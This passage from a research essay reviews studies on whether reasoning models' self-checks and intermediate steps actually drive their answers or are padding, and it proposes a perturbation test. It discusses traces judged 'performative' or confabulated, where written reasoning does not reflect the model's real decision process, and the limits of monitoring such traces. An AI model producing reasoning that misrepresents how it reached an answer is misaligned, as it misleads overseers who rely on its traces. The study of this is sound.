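Lee and colleagues made a more systematic comparison using ReasoningFlow, their scheme for drawing argument graphs of traces. They compared the links in these graphs with Bogdan and colleagues' attention-masking scores, which measure how directly one step affects the wording of another. If a model follows the argument it writes, a step should depend most on its premises. For QwQ-32B on competition problems, the masking scores predicted the links better than chance, but no better than picking the nearest steps. Most of the apparent agreement arose because a step's premises and the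 steps that affect it most both tend to be nearby.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores its own argument. In the pen trace, ReasoningFlow's rules link step 2, where the 60 first appears, to the subtraction, even if the model read the 60 from the restatement in step 4. If it did, masking step 2 would change little. The links are also imperfect because a language model drew them.

*ATTNPO* (2026) reports a better match. A language model's attention is divided among many components called heads, and *ATTNPO* finds some that attend to essential steps and not to redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. The researchers ranked the steps of correct traces using the head that best separated the two kinds. Removing the lowest-ranked 30% of steps had little effect on the model's success, while removing the highest-ranked 30% lowered it. Success means that at least one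 of 32 attempts was right, which is a lenient standard. The two findings are compatible because a head can show that a step matters without showing which later step it supports, and because *ATTNPO* selected the best head, whereas masking blocks a step from every head.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reader can tell from the text which steps matter to the model. They had small Qwen3 models finish each trace 50 times from every step boundary. They counted a step as consequential if, with at least 95% confidence, it changed the chance of reaching the original final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one set of traces, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential.

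Judges then had to find those steps by reading. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and guessing would give about 0.02. Because 50 attempts give only a rough estimate of a step's effect, even a perfect judge would be expected to score no higher than about 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that limit. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task reached about 0.3 on traces with wrong answers, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on traces with right answers.

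The paper gives an example of two remarks that look similar but had very different effects. While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because it had found a wrong sign. Du and colleagues consider the two remarks indistinguishable, which is a slight exaggeration because only the second names something specific to check. Still, a judge model failed to pick out the consequential steps in this trace.

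Du and colleagues acknowledge that, as in other resampling tests, a logically necessary step such as the multiplication in the pen trace may have no measurable effect. A judge that correctly called such a step important to the argument would be wrong by this measure, so these results don't show that judges fail to recognize padding.

### Is checking deliberation?

How a measure defines an important step matters most for checks. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) calls a step important if removing it would lose the correct answer, and searches for the shortest set of steps that is enough to reach that answer. A check that passes will rarely belong to such a set, so this definition classes most checks as unimportant regardless of what they do.

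Models' remarks about their own work carry information about its quality. Lee and colleagues studied math and science steps from reasoning models and found that 78.1% of steps with a positive remark were right, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain remark and 45.6% of those with a negative one. On debate topics, positive remarks went with stronger arguments. Someone monitoring a trace can learn from these remarks, although more than a fifth of the praised steps were wrong and nearly half of the criticized ones were right. But a remark can be accurate without affecting what the model does next.

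The argument for calling most checks padding is that they rarely change anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps of four models on competition math. Steps in which a model reflects on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of a trace. They were most common on MATH-500, whose problems are easier than the AIME's, so models don't seem to reflect most when they most need to. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about half of the reflections rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it.

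*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) classifies 1,704 steps from 314 traces as confabulated because the model was already committed to an answer. The answer never changed during any of these steps, and 90.1% of them moved its probability by less than 0.001. The paper argues that real verification would have led to at least some revisions. That follows only if the traces include wrong answers that a check could have caught, and selecting steps where the model had already settled on an answer may exclude those cases. Confidence also often jumps at a commitment boundary, and a probe can predict the answer to an easy question from the start. These findings also suggest that such steps are not real verification, but they have the same weakness.

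The case for calling checks deliberation comes from what happens when they lead to corrections and when they are suppressed. In ReasoningFlow's traces, explicit corrections raised the share of right steps from 64% to 84%, although this means that most of the steps that models "corrected" were already right. Long and colleagues tried suppressing every recheck. Whenever a model began to recheck a result, their program inserted a sentence stating that no further checking was needed. Traces became 11% to 13% shorter, and the three models' average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The loss was small but consistent, with accuracy falling in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test.

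Part of that loss could come from the inserted sentence, which tells the model that a result is fine when it may not be. A neutral sentence of the same length would be a better control. Long and colleagues also tried suppressing a recheck only when at least 80% of similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Traces were still 8% to 9% shorter, while accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Some rechecks can evidently be removed without harm, and past results help identify them.

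A high rate of confirmation is weak evidence for padding. Suppose 10% of a model's intermediate results are wrong, and its checks catch 60% of the wrong ones but also overturn 1% of the right ones. The checks then change 6% + 0.9% = 6.9% of the results and confirm the other 93.1%, which is within the range Long and colleagues found. Yet the share of right results rises from 90% to 95.1%, so the checks remove about half of the errors. A check that always passed would have a similar confirmation rate, 100%, but would remove no errors.

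Showing that checks are padding therefore requires evidence that they pass at the same rate whether the earlier result is right or wrong. The best evidence comes from earlier studies, cited by Lee and colleagues, in which most checks of a finished answer ended by restating it, correct or not. The evidence is mixed even for these checks, because Long and colleagues quote a test in which stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

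Interpreting a check as deliberation requires evidence that its outcome depends on whether the earlier result is right, and that what the model writes next depends on that outcome. Successful corrections are not enough, since they don't include the errors that checks missed. The True-Thinking Score tests part of this dependence by altering the numbers in earlier steps, but it supplies the check ready-made and forces an answer immediately afterwards, so the model never has to carry out the check or act on it.

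One could test this directly on the pen trace by changing step 5 to the incorrect 60 − 18 = 32 and letting the model write its own check. If the model adds 32 and 18, gets 50, and goes back to the subtraction, it is deliberating. If it writes 32 + 18 = 60 and moves on, the check is padding, even though it looks like a careful one. Repeating the test many times, with both correct and incorrect subtractions, would show how often checks catch errors and how often they raise false alarms.
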